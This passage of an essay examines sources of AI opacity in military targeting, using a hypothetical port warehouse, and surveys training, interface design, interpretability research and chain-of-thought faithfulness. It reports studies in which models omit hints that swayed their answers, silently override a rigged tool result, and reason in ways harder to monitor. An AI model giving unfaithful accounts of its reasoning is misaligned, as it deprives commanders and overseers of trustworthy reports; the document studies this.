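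Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove West Point's teaching explains the cadets' results. The cadets did know more about AI, and scored about twice as high on the quiz. But in the statistical model, being a cadet significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, while AI background and performance in the practice rounds did not. Cadets may differ from other students in discipline or motivation. They also took the test three years after the public did, though Kahn and colleagues think the delay matters little because the task requires no technical knowledge.

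The cadets also paid attention to testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, since a commander should care how developers tested a system. However, one sentence without figures was enough to influence the cadets, and a vendor could truthfully write that sentence about a detector it had tested extensively on inland depots.

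There is less evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. These conditions are reasonable, but the survey measured attitudes, and an officer with these attitudes could still approve a wrong target when busy.

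Medical research bears more directly on whether training works. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias in diagnoses made with a language model, though it may have reduced it. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people who reported more professional experience relied less on an AI system, though they might also ignore good advice. Their experience was with tissue samples, not AI. By analogy, an analyst who has studied many warehouses might resist a wrong label better than an officer who has just taken an AI course, but neither study tested this.

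Together, the results provide some evidence that knowing about AI helps people use it, but little evidence that a course alone would protect the commander.

### Courses and drills

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and are less prone to automation bias.

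Kahn and colleagues write that all West Point cadets, including those who study English or political science, learn the basics of AI and how to work with it responsibly. The academy's theme for 2024–2025, "The Human and the Machine", was about leadership on a battlefield with autonomous systems and AI. The commander at the port needs something narrower, because the habit of asking which buildings the testers used would help more there than general familiarity with AI tools.

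The West Point experiment cannot show whether the teaching works, because all the cadets receive it. A proper evaluation would give the course to some officers immediately and to others later, show both groups the same target lists with planted errors, and count the wrong labels they approved and the right ones they rejected. A headquarters could repeat the test regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too much on AI. At the port, the organisers of an exercise could put a known furniture depot on the list with a score of 0.95 and record who objected. This drill would also show whether people had forgotten what they learned on the course.

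### Better interfaces

A well-designed interface can help untrained users. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people followed a machine's mistaken recommendations less often when they had to make their own decision first. An analyst at the port could label the warehouse from the pictures before seeing the detector's label. Explanations help less reliably unless they make an answer easy to check. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

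The designer could also do the arithmetic for the commander. Instead of "0.91", the screen might show "in scans like this one, about 1 in 40 buildings with this score holds missiles", which a commander can understand without training. But that figure depends on someone's estimate of how common missile stores are at the port, and if the estimate is wrong, the figure will be wrong too. The designer should therefore display the estimate beside the result so that an intelligence officer can challenge it.

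### Judging people and machines together

Pfaff argues that testing the software alone is not enough, because a headquarters produces its knowledge through people, models, screens and procedures working together. Pfaff compares this to a ship, where no single sailor does all the navigation and the crew depends on charts and instruments. The evaluation Pfaff proposes would judge how well the whole arrangement fits the environment it has to work in.

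The monograph proposes thirteen measures of this "fit", in three groups. Some concern the picture the system gives its users, including whether it is accurate, up to date and clear about uncertainty. Others concern whether the explanations that people and machines form from that picture are plausible and consistent with other knowledge. The rest concern the quality of the resulting decisions and whether the arrangement improves in response to feedback. Staff would score every measure in each targeting cycle and track changes in the scores.

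This approach could catch problems that an officer's exam or a test of the detector would miss. For example, the officer may know all about rare targets and the detector may perform as promised, but the interface may not show whether the drone scanned the whole port or followed a tip. The approach also suits commanders with limited training, who rely on many tools the way they rely on radar. Pfaff attributes their trust in such tools to calibration, established procedures and a culture in which people check and challenge.

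Pfaff reports no trial of the measures, and some of them depend on the opinions of the people being assessed. One aim is "cognitive resonance", a term Pfaff takes from other researchers for the match between a system's recommendations and its user's preferences and expectations. If a headquarters wrongly expected missiles in the warehouse, a detector that wrongly reported them could have high cognitive resonance. Pfaff acknowledges that judging a system by experience can reinforce people's biases. The staff also cannot score a strike if they never learn its result.

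Pfaff accepts ordinary reliability tests for labels that people can check against pictures. The case for measuring fit is stronger for plans and estimates of an enemy's intentions, where there may be no right answer to compare with. At the port, the proposal would be most useful in exercises where the organisers know what each building contains and can see how the whole headquarters performs.

### Expert advisers

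The quickest remedy is to add a trained technical adviser to the staff. The adviser could read the sixty pages before the operation, find the result for ports in winter, and tell the commander that the detector is often wrong there.

A commander who cannot judge the detector may be equally unable to judge a technical adviser, and would then depend on a person instead of a machine. Pfaff cites the philosopher Rico Hauswald's distinction between experts and epistemic authorities, who are experts able to pass their expertise on to people who lack it. An adviser who only says that the score is reliable leaves the commander as dependent as before. If the adviser instead explains that, in a scan like this one, only one in forty buildings with this score holds missiles, and shows the count from the test, the commander can check the reasoning, put it to the legal adviser, and apply it to the eighth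 building on the list.

The commander still has to trust that the adviser read the report correctly. Commanders depend on lawyers and weather forecasters in the same way, and armed forces manage this with qualifications, second opinions and records of past advice. Records help less here, because a target label is harder to check than a weather forecast. If the vendor supplies the adviser, the commander is also relying on the company to assess its own product.

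Time is a harder problem. At the rate of about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, a single adviser working around the clock would have just over four minutes for each. Advisers would help more by writing standing instructions, like the one about long sheds, and discussing only unusual cases. The commander would then need enough training to recognise these and call the adviser.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. They argue that a commander who knows little about an opaque system should by default not use it, unless working without it would use up the judgement needed for other critical decisions. Even then, the commander should first look for more predictable tools, hand work to subordinates or quickly learn more about the system. If the commander still has to use it, tight limits on the place and time of its use can compensate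 for some of the uncertainty. Someone with no idea what mistakes the system makes should not use it at all.

This is sound advice for a system that a commander can choose to switch on. It is harder to follow when a target list arrives every morning, though the commander can still refuse to strike a target on the basis of its score alone. Wood and Rebera also suggest that people who delegated tasks to an opaque system should have almost no capacity for judgement left at the end of the day, because otherwise they delegated too early. That seems unwise in a headquarters, because it leaves no reserve for a surprise and an exhausted commander is more likely to approve a wrong label.

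### What an untrained user fails to understand

Lack of training hardly affects source knowledge, since anyone can understand that a photograph is eleven days old, though interpreting the photograph takes skill. In practice, it most impairs design knowledge, because a commander who has the complete test results may draw the wrong conclusion from them and may feel better informed than someone who never saw the report. It also reduces run transparency, because it usually takes a technician to notice from a long computer log that half the drone frames are missing.

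How much functional and structural transparency an officer gains from technical training depends on the kind of system. The logistics officer lacked both for the convoy tool but could gain both by learning to read its code. The same training would give an officer some structural transparency for the detector, but would not reveal the general rule the detector uses to distinguish a missile store from a furniture depot.

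## The intrinsic complexity of learned models

Suppose the headquarters at the port borrows an engineer who has built image detectors for ten years. The engineer is on the LANTERN list and has a month to study the vendor's code, training pictures, test results and weights. By the end, the engineer can report how old the photograph was, how many winter ports the training pictures included, and whether every drone frame arrived. The engineer can also rerun the calculation and get 0.91. But the engineer may still have no good answer if the commander asks why the detector picked out this warehouse and not the grain store next door.

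This opacity comes from the model's intrinsic complexity, meaning the features that keep even a skilled person with full access from following how the model reaches its outputs. Müller's "deep opacity" is roughly the same idea. Publishing the weights doesn't reduce this opacity, because it only gives more people access to numbers they can't interpret.

### Adding features and combining them

Some models are easy to follow. Suppose the detector used a formula with four features, each of which counts as 1 if the building has it and 0 if not:

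score = 0.35 × fence + 0.30 × lorries at night + 0.16 × long roof + 0.10 × guard post

The warehouse has a long roof, lorries at night, a fence and a guard post, so it scores 0.91. The grain store has only the roof and the lorries, so it scores 0.46, and the commander can see why the scores differ. An analyst can also challenge a single term. If the lorries are there because a ferry unloads furniture after dark, the analyst can remove that term, which lowers the warehouse's score to 0.61 and takes it off the list if headquarters includes only buildings above 0.80.

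Now suppose that this enemy keeps missiles in two kinds of building. Long-term stores have a fence and little traffic. Temporary stores have lorries at night but no fence, because a new fence would attract attention. Buildings with both are mostly commercial depots, and buildings with neither are mostly empty. A model trained on such buildings might give these scores:

| Fence | Lorries at night | Score |
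|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |

In this table, the fence adds 0.8 to the score of a quiet building but takes 0.8 off the score of a busy one. No formula that adds one number for the fence and another for the lorries can reproduce this. Each feature alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so such a formula would give a building with both a score of 1.7, but its score in the table is 0.1.

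A very small neural network can reproduce it with two hidden units, which are intermediate sums between the inputs and the output:

- A = fence + lorries
- B = fence + lorries − 1, or 0 if the result is negative
- score = 0.1 + 0.8 × A − 1.6 × B

For a building with only a fence, unit A is 1 and unit B is 0, so the score is 0.9. With both a fence and lorries, A is 2 and B is 1, and the score falls back to 0.1. The fence and the lorries each enter both units with a weight of 1. An engineer who looks only at those weights can't tell whether a fence makes a building more or less likely to appear on the target list, and has to trace the whole calculation to find out.

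For a model with two yes-or-no features, an engineer can print a table of the output for every combination of them. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the table's length, so 20 features need more than a million rows. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs and about 166 million groups of three, and the inputs in any of these might affect the output only in combination.

### From two million weights to 685 billion

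A network might have 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer has a weight for each input, which makes a million weights. The second layer has another million, and the output unit has 1,000. The total is 2,001,000 weights, plus 2,001 constants like the −1 in unit B. Reading all these numbers at one per second, without stopping, would take about 23 days.

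This network is tiny by current standards. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with open weights, the largest of which, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, has 685 billion parameters (weights and constants). That is about 340,000 times as many as the small network has, and reading them at the same speed would take almost 22,000 years. The model uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, but reading those alone would take more than a thousand years.

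Size is only part of the difficulty. If a formula added a million separate terms, a computer could still list the ten largest for any building, and the analyst could check those. Burrell argues in *How the machine "thinks"* that the difficulty comes from the interplay of data and algorithm. A competent programmer can write the code that trains a small network in under a hundred lines, a colleague can read it in an afternoon, and anyone can look at the training pictures. But nobody wrote the detector's rule, which arises only when the program fits the weights to the pictures.

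This is the main difference between the detector and the convoy tool with its 300 handwritten rules. Somebody had a reason for the tool's 10 per cent safety margin on bridges, and a reader who finds that line of code can ask what it was, but no such reason exists for any particular weight in the detector. Tran (2026) likewise argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even full access to a large model's weights may not reveal what caused a given output.

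### Models simple enough to read

The most direct remedy is to use a readable model, such as the four-feature formula. Other examples are short lists of if–then rules and small decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. These models give full functional transparency because the rule itself is the explanation, and structural transparency takes little extra work when the program is short.

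Such a model needs inputs that people can understand. Before the formula can count a fence, a person or, more usually, a neural network has to find the fence in the photograph. If the network mistakes a hedge for a fence, the analyst can see that the supposed fence contributed 0.35, but not why the network made the mistake. This is still an improvement, because the analyst can look at the photograph and see the hedge.

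Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Tran describes the prevailing view as a trade-off between readability and accuracy, while advocates of readable models reply that small gains in performance can't justify opacity where the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, their best-known defender, went further in 2019, arguing that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the data form a table with meaningful columns. In the standard example, a few rules about age and past offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Rudin and colleagues also built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and their accuracy at identifying bird species was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks.

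We can infer little about target lists from the court and bird examples, and it is hard to find a published comparison for any military decision aid. The claim is most likely to carry over to work that already uses tables, such as predicting which lorries will break down or ranking supply routes. It is more doubtful for finding camouflaged launchers in drone footage, where a single pixel means nothing. No readable model comes close to a large language model at summarising intercepts. The commander's target list depends on image detection and, increasingly, on language models, so the claim has the least support for the task where headquarters would most like to rely on it.

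A military could compare a readable detector with an opaque one at modest cost by running both on the same 1,000 buildings, including ports in winter. Suppose the readable detector mislabels 60 and the opaque one 50. Because analysts can see the readable detector's reasons, they might catch 30 of its errors but only 10 of the opaque one's. That would leave 30 errors from the readable detector and 40 from the opaque one. The experiments Buijsman cites suggest that people may catch far fewer errors than this, so the test has to include the analysts.

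### Explanations produced after the fact

If the headquarters keeps the opaque detector, it can add software that explains each output afterwards. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, do this by changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes. LIME makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple additive formula to their scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP divides the difference between the case's score and the average score among the features. Each feature's share is the average amount by which revealing it changes the score, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

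The fence example shows how SHAP and LIME can give different results. The quiet building with a fence scores 0.9, and if all four types of building are equally common, the average score is 0.5. SHAP divides the difference of 0.4 equally, giving 0.2 to the fence and 0.2 to the absence of lorries. If an engineer sets LIME to use only the very closest copies, it gives the fence almost 0.8, because removing the fence alone lowers the score to 0.1.

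Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An analyst who reads "fence: +0.2" may expect the building to score 0.7 without its fence, when it would score 0.1. Neither figure shows that the fence would lower the building's score once lorries began to arrive.

Tran reports that such methods contradict each other about the same outputs in practice, and that they identify correlations, not causes. Tran regards many of these explanations as plausible rationalisations that may have little to do with what the model did. That warning is fair when the explanation concerns a single target, but the methods can still expose a crude mistake. In one well-known experiment, the inventors of LIME deliberately trained a model to label huskies as wolves when there was snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the model before they saw the explanations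 and 3 did afterwards. An explanation that kept highlighting the railway line beside a shed could similarly have alerted the detector's engineers.

After-the-fact explanation therefore restores some functional transparency, mostly as a short list of the features that mattered, which Creel accepts as partial transparency. It works best when engineers search hundreds of cases for a pattern, and is much weaker as a commander's justification for striking one building.

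### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a model directly, which LIME and SHAP do not do. When a model processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation, and the researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they combine. One obstacle is that a single unit may respond to things that seem unrelated, so it is often unclear what it represents.

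In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, and studied that stand-in. It used 30 million "features" that often correspond to a recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. They then tested the graph on the real model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

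In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, although it also used a more direct shortcut.

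Such an account would be valuable after a mistaken strike. If a language model had written the entry for the warehouse, investigators could suppress its features for long crates and see whether it still wrote "missile store". But they might well fail to get a clear result. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even their successes cover a small fraction of what the model does. The stand-in doesn't match the original exactly, so they make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

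Grouping the features by hand also takes a long time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to a language model, and the automated method found the middle step in 97 of 100 simple questions about capitals. The researchers knew what the middle step should be. Nobody would know this for a two-page assessment of a port, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work there.

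A newer technique translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

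In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate tracing method supported this reading. A commander could similarly be wrong about the source of information if a language model appeared to report the result of a database search but had ignored it.

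However, the descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur, and check important findings by other means. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also shows that a good reconstruction score does not prove that a description is true. The researchers started training one such system, for a much smaller model, on deliberately implausible statements. After training, 99.3 per cent of the system's statements were still implausible, yet it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the others.

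Cammarata took a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the apparent tangle inside these models. A neuron in an early image model had become famous for responding to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape they share. After changes to that model's design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron responses serve one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. If this is right, an image detector like the one at the port could become much easier to study.

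Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. The two percentages count different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Unit A in the small network clearly counts how many of two features a building has, but an engineer who knows this still can't say how a fence affects the score without also knowing about unit B and the weights that follow both units.

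Two leading teams have meanwhile turned to more limited goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December. The Anthropic team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now works more on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mainly cites the urgency of current safety problems and doesn't call full understanding impossible, but a military buying systems for the next few years should not count on it.

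This research currently restores only fragments of functional and structural transparency, and only for specialists who have the weights and a few days to work. It can also recover design knowledge. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the engineers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. In another test, automated auditors without access to a model's training data identified what had made it misbehave. A Pentagon evaluator who had a vendor's weights but not its data might find this more useful than an explanation of a single label.

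### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the warehouse, a model might write that the fence is new, that lorries arrive only at night and that two men mentioned long crates, and then conclude "probable missile store". The steps are in plain English, so the commander needs no specialist to read them. They provide functional transparency only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually influenced the answer.

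Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue added, such as a remark that somebody believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark evidently influenced it, and a faithful account should mention it. Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In Young's own study of 12 open-weight models over 41,832 runs, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training methods affected these rates more than model size did.

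Models mentioned only 53.9 per cent of the hints that play on their tendency to agree with people. An analyst who types "we think number seven is a missile store" gives such a hint. If Young's figure held in a headquarters, the model's explanation would omit the analyst's remark in nearly half of the cases where the remark had changed the answer. The commander would then read reasons about fences and lorries and mistake them for an independent opinion.

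An interface that shows only the models' final answers would hide many acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' preliminary "thinking" but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Some written reasoning seems to have little to do with the choice of answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its written steps were still 96 per cent as similar as when its answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If a model can give nearly the same reasoning for labelling a building a "missile store" as for labelling it a "furniture depot", that reasoning can't explain why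 it chose one label over the other.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written steps and checks whether what follows changes. It finds that the steps' effect on what follows also depends on how difficult the task is. A faithfulness rate measured on exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness in target assessments.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It did find that the final answer step was less faithful when the model was less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An evaluator who can measure the faithfulness of that step might use it to flag doubtful answers, but a commander can't see it by reading the text.

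Newer models may make the problem worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Even so, an analyst can check the written steps as claims about the warehouse. If one of them is that the fence is new, the analyst can look at last year's photograph. A new fence is evidence about the building whether or not it influenced the model. The commander can then justify a decision with the evidence the analyst has checked, much as Buijsman's doctors justify a diagnosis with test results. But written reasoning is an unreliable source of functional transparency, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

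### Using a system that nobody fully understands

A military can also accept that part of the model will stay opaque and limit the damage. The simplest way is to narrow the model's use, because the tasks it is given partly determine how much complexity the military has to deal with. Commanders could confine the detector to inland depots in summer, where it has a good record. Or they could let it choose where to send a drone but not allow a strike based on its score.

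Testing can show how broadly a detector's use should be permitted. Suppose testers try the detector on 300 port buildings in winter and it labels every one correctly. A detector with a 1 per cent error rate would still pass this test about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. The testers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but only for buildings and conditions like those in the test. The result would no longer apply if an enemy started painting the roofs.

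Tran compares military AI to medicines, which regulators have approved without fully understanding how they work. Regulators rely on clinical trials, approval in stages and monitoring after a drug goes on sale. The first two transfer well to military AI. Monitoring is harder because nobody may ever inspect a building destroyed in a strike, whereas doctors usually see what happens to a patient.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, published in July 2026, Wood (2026) extends the earlier comparison with dogs and proposes that each opaque system have handlers who know it from personal experience. They would work with it from training onwards, as the handler of a combat dog does. During training they would learn what data the system uses, watch its mistakes and try to trick or "break" it. In the field they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, stop a strike if they were not, and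 bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards they would help diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Similarly, pilots and tank crews develop a sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Wood thinks handlers would form such "gut feelings" about an AI system, which would be a quick check when there was no time for another. Wood also gives explanations a larger role in this paper than before, suggesting that they might help a handler who already knows the system well but might equally dull the handler's instincts.

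In the warehouse example, a handler might have spent months running the detector on pictures of furniture depots, snow-covered roofs and sheds beside railways. On seeing number seven, the handler might tell the commander that the detector often gets buildings like this wrong in winter. The training pictures come with the right answers, so the handler would also find out whether the detector was right, which a commander often can't do after a strike.

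That advantage shrinks once the system is used in war. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only when the surroundings are fairly regular and people get good feedback. A handler may have both conditions when judging training pictures but neither at an unfamiliar port. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and considers this the most important thing for handlers to learn.

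Retraining a detector may remove its old weaknesses and add new ones, so the handler has to start again after each update. Wood points out that a mistake in one networked system can spread to many weapons at once, and concludes that AI needs closer handling than animals do. A system with 100,000 users would need a great many handlers, or a few whose warnings reached everyone. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and reports no trial of it. A trial could test whether handlers predict a detector's errors on new buildings better than officers who have only read the test report.

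Limiting a model to narrow uses and testing it both rely on knowledge of its design, and operators become familiar with its behaviour by working with it. None of this explains why the model produced a particular output. If 97 out of 100 similar labels were right, a commander knows that the model is probably right to label a building a missile store, but not whether this label is an error. An operator's unease about the label is a good reason to send another drone, but it would be little help to an investigator who wanted to know why the model had labelled the building that way.

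### What the expert still lacks

The engineer who spent a month with the detector mainly lacks functional transparency. Experiments and after-the-fact explanations can reveal parts of the detector's rule, such as its bias toward sheds beside railways, but not all of it.

Structural transparency is also incomplete. The engineer can read all the code and look up any weight, but usually can't say which weights carry out which part of the rule.

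Complexity affects the other three kinds much less. The engineer has full source knowledge of the photograph and the intercept. Design knowledge is nearly complete because the training pictures and test results are available, although nobody can reliably trace a particular tendency of the detector to the pictures that produced it. Run transparency is affected least, since a computer can record every number in the calculation. If a language model picks its words partly at random, the record must also include the random choices. The engineer could use such a record to prove that half the drone frames were missing, or that all of them arrived and the score really was 0.91.

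## Whether the four sources are really distinct

With every clearance, all the vendor's files and ten years of experience, the engineer still can't say why the detector picked the warehouse and not the grain store. Complexity therefore seems to be a different problem from secrecy or lack of training. The argument for separating all four sources runs as follows:

1. Each source has a different cause.
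2. Removing one source leaves the others in place.
3. Each source needs a different remedy.
4. A headquarters that chooses a remedy without finding the cause may therefore choose one that does nothing.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because each source can occur alone. Only classification hides the telephone call, which any officer could follow if the listening service released the transcript. The convoy tool is neither secret nor complicated, but an officer who can't program can't read it. The engineer's only obstacle is complexity. COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, illustrates vendor secrecy alone. *Through a Glass, Darkly: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Opacity* (Chesterman, 2020) reports that its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and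 education. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess this equation. However, the company treats the details as a trade secret.

The third premise is too strong, because some remedies work against more than one source of opacity. Sending another drone helps whatever the cause, since film of crews carrying missile tubes doesn't depend on the detector. Cleared evaluators who sign a confidentiality agreement can get past both classification and vendor secrecy. But each source also has a remedy that does little against the others (admission to a compartment, a disclosure clause, a course in statistics, a simpler model), and that is enough to support the conclusion. For example, a headquarters that lacks the transcript and buys explanation software will learn that the fence raised the score but still won't know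 about the call.

### Removing the sources one at a time

The second premise can be tested with the case of the joint commander at the port, who starts outside LANTERN with a rank, a label and a score of 0.91.

| What the commander receives | What the commander can now learn | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance, including LANTERN | What the two men said, and that their call sent the drone to the warehouse | How the vendor tested the detector |
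| The weights | Almost nothing directly, though staff can now keep and rerun the model | How the vendor tested the detector |
| The vendor's other files | The test report, the training data and the system prompt | What the test results mean for this port |
| Expert skill | Which results apply to a port in winter, and how far the tip changes the meaning of 0.91 | Why the detector picked this warehouse and not the grain store |

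Something remains unknown after every step, as the premise implies. The weights add the least information, although people who want a vendor to "open the black box" often ask for them first. A commander who obtained only the weights would have the company's most valuable secret but still wouldn't know how the detector performs at ports.

The other three sources can also remain when complexity is reduced first. If the headquarters begins by replacing the detector with the four-feature formula, it removes most of the complexity, but the listening service can still withhold the transcript. The vendor can still keep the formula's numbers secret, as the owner of COMPAS does, and an officer who can't read a formula still needs help.

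However, the table can't show how much of the commander's ignorance each source caused, because what each step adds depends on the order of the steps. If the commander had gained expert skill first, they could have asked excellent questions but would have had nothing to read. The same skill is far more useful once the test report has arrived.

### Two other ways to divide opacity

Müller sorts opacity by who is unable to know why a system produced its output. In "shallow" opacity, the people affected don't know, but the institution that runs the system could find out. In "standard" opacity, the experts don't know either, because machine learning produced the rule the system follows. In "deep" opacity, nobody could know, however hard they tried.

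Deep opacity, as Müller uses the term, is a privacy problem in which nobody can say what a set of data might one day reveal. Despite its name, it isn't an extreme form of model complexity, which is closer to Müller's standard opacity. Analysts can try the methods they have, but they can't rule out a future method or a second dataset that exposes more. People have released databases they thought were anonymous, and others have then identified individuals in them. At the port, this would trouble an official who had to decide whether to give an ally the detector's weights and couldn't prove that nobody would ever extract LANTERN material from them. The commander doesn't need to know what the weights might reveal to decide on a strike.

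Müller's division puts classification and vendor secrecy together, because in both cases somebody could explain more and has decided not to. This is a useful reminder that some people are ignorant because others have the power to withhold information. But Müller adds that users facing shallow opacity have no control over the output and so aren't responsible for it. That fits a person whose bank has refused them a credit card, but a commander remains responsible for a strike no matter who is withholding the transcript. The division also has no obvious place for the logistics officer with the convoy tool, from whom nobody is hiding anything.

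Chesterman sorts opacity by what the law can do about it. A court can order a company to disclose a "proprietary" system and can call experts to explain a "complex" one. Neither remedy works for a "naturally" opaque system, such as one built by deep learning. The remaining options are to develop new kinds of explanation, accept that some outputs have none, or bar machines from making the decision. The label "complex" can mislead, because Chesterman uses it for systems that a specialist can explain.

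| Source | Müller | Chesterman |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Shallow | No category |
| Vendor secrecy | Shallow | Proprietary |
| Lack of training | No clear category | Complex |
| Intrinsic complexity | Standard | Natural |

Sorting the four sources by remedy shows whom to ask for help, but an available remedy may go unused. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't examine how the software had reached the score. The state's supreme court replied that the judge hadn't known either, and so hadn't relied on anything Loomis was denied. It upheld the sentence and required a written warning with future scores, but the formula stayed secret.

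Chesterman leaves out classification but compares opacity with state secrecy. He suggests that opacity may be worse, because some part of the government can at least see what it has classified. This is a good reason to treat the two as distinct. Somebody can tell the commander what the men said on the telephone, but not the detector's full rule, which nobody can state.

### Whether complexity is a choice

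A military that buys a detector its own engineers can't understand has chosen to do so. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that calling a system inscrutable is a category error because it blames the machine for what its designers and operators decided. They judged the system fit for a purpose, so they must have had reasons, which others can examine. Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanistically, but argues that anyone who deploys one without adequate understanding has chosen inscrutability, perhaps out of laziness, and would call that malpractice.

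Cofone and Strandburg (2026) add a motive for making systems opaque in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, which deals mainly with civilian decisions such as hiring and lending. A principal–agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf pursues their own interests instead. Here the public is the principal, and the agent is whoever builds or uses the system. Because the agent's choice of algorithm affects how opaque the results will be, the agent may prefer one that nobody can check. By the same reasoning, a vendor could use complexity as a form of secrecy, getting much of the benefit of a trade secret by selling a model too complex to question.

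How far complexity is a choice depends on how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. In credit scoring, the loss seems to be small. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a dispute between Breiman, a statistician who believed that accurate models had to be complicated, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley reported that medium-sized decision trees with simple additive formulas at the ends of their branches were both accurate and readable. Experiments with newer credit data also found no trade-off between accuracy and readability.

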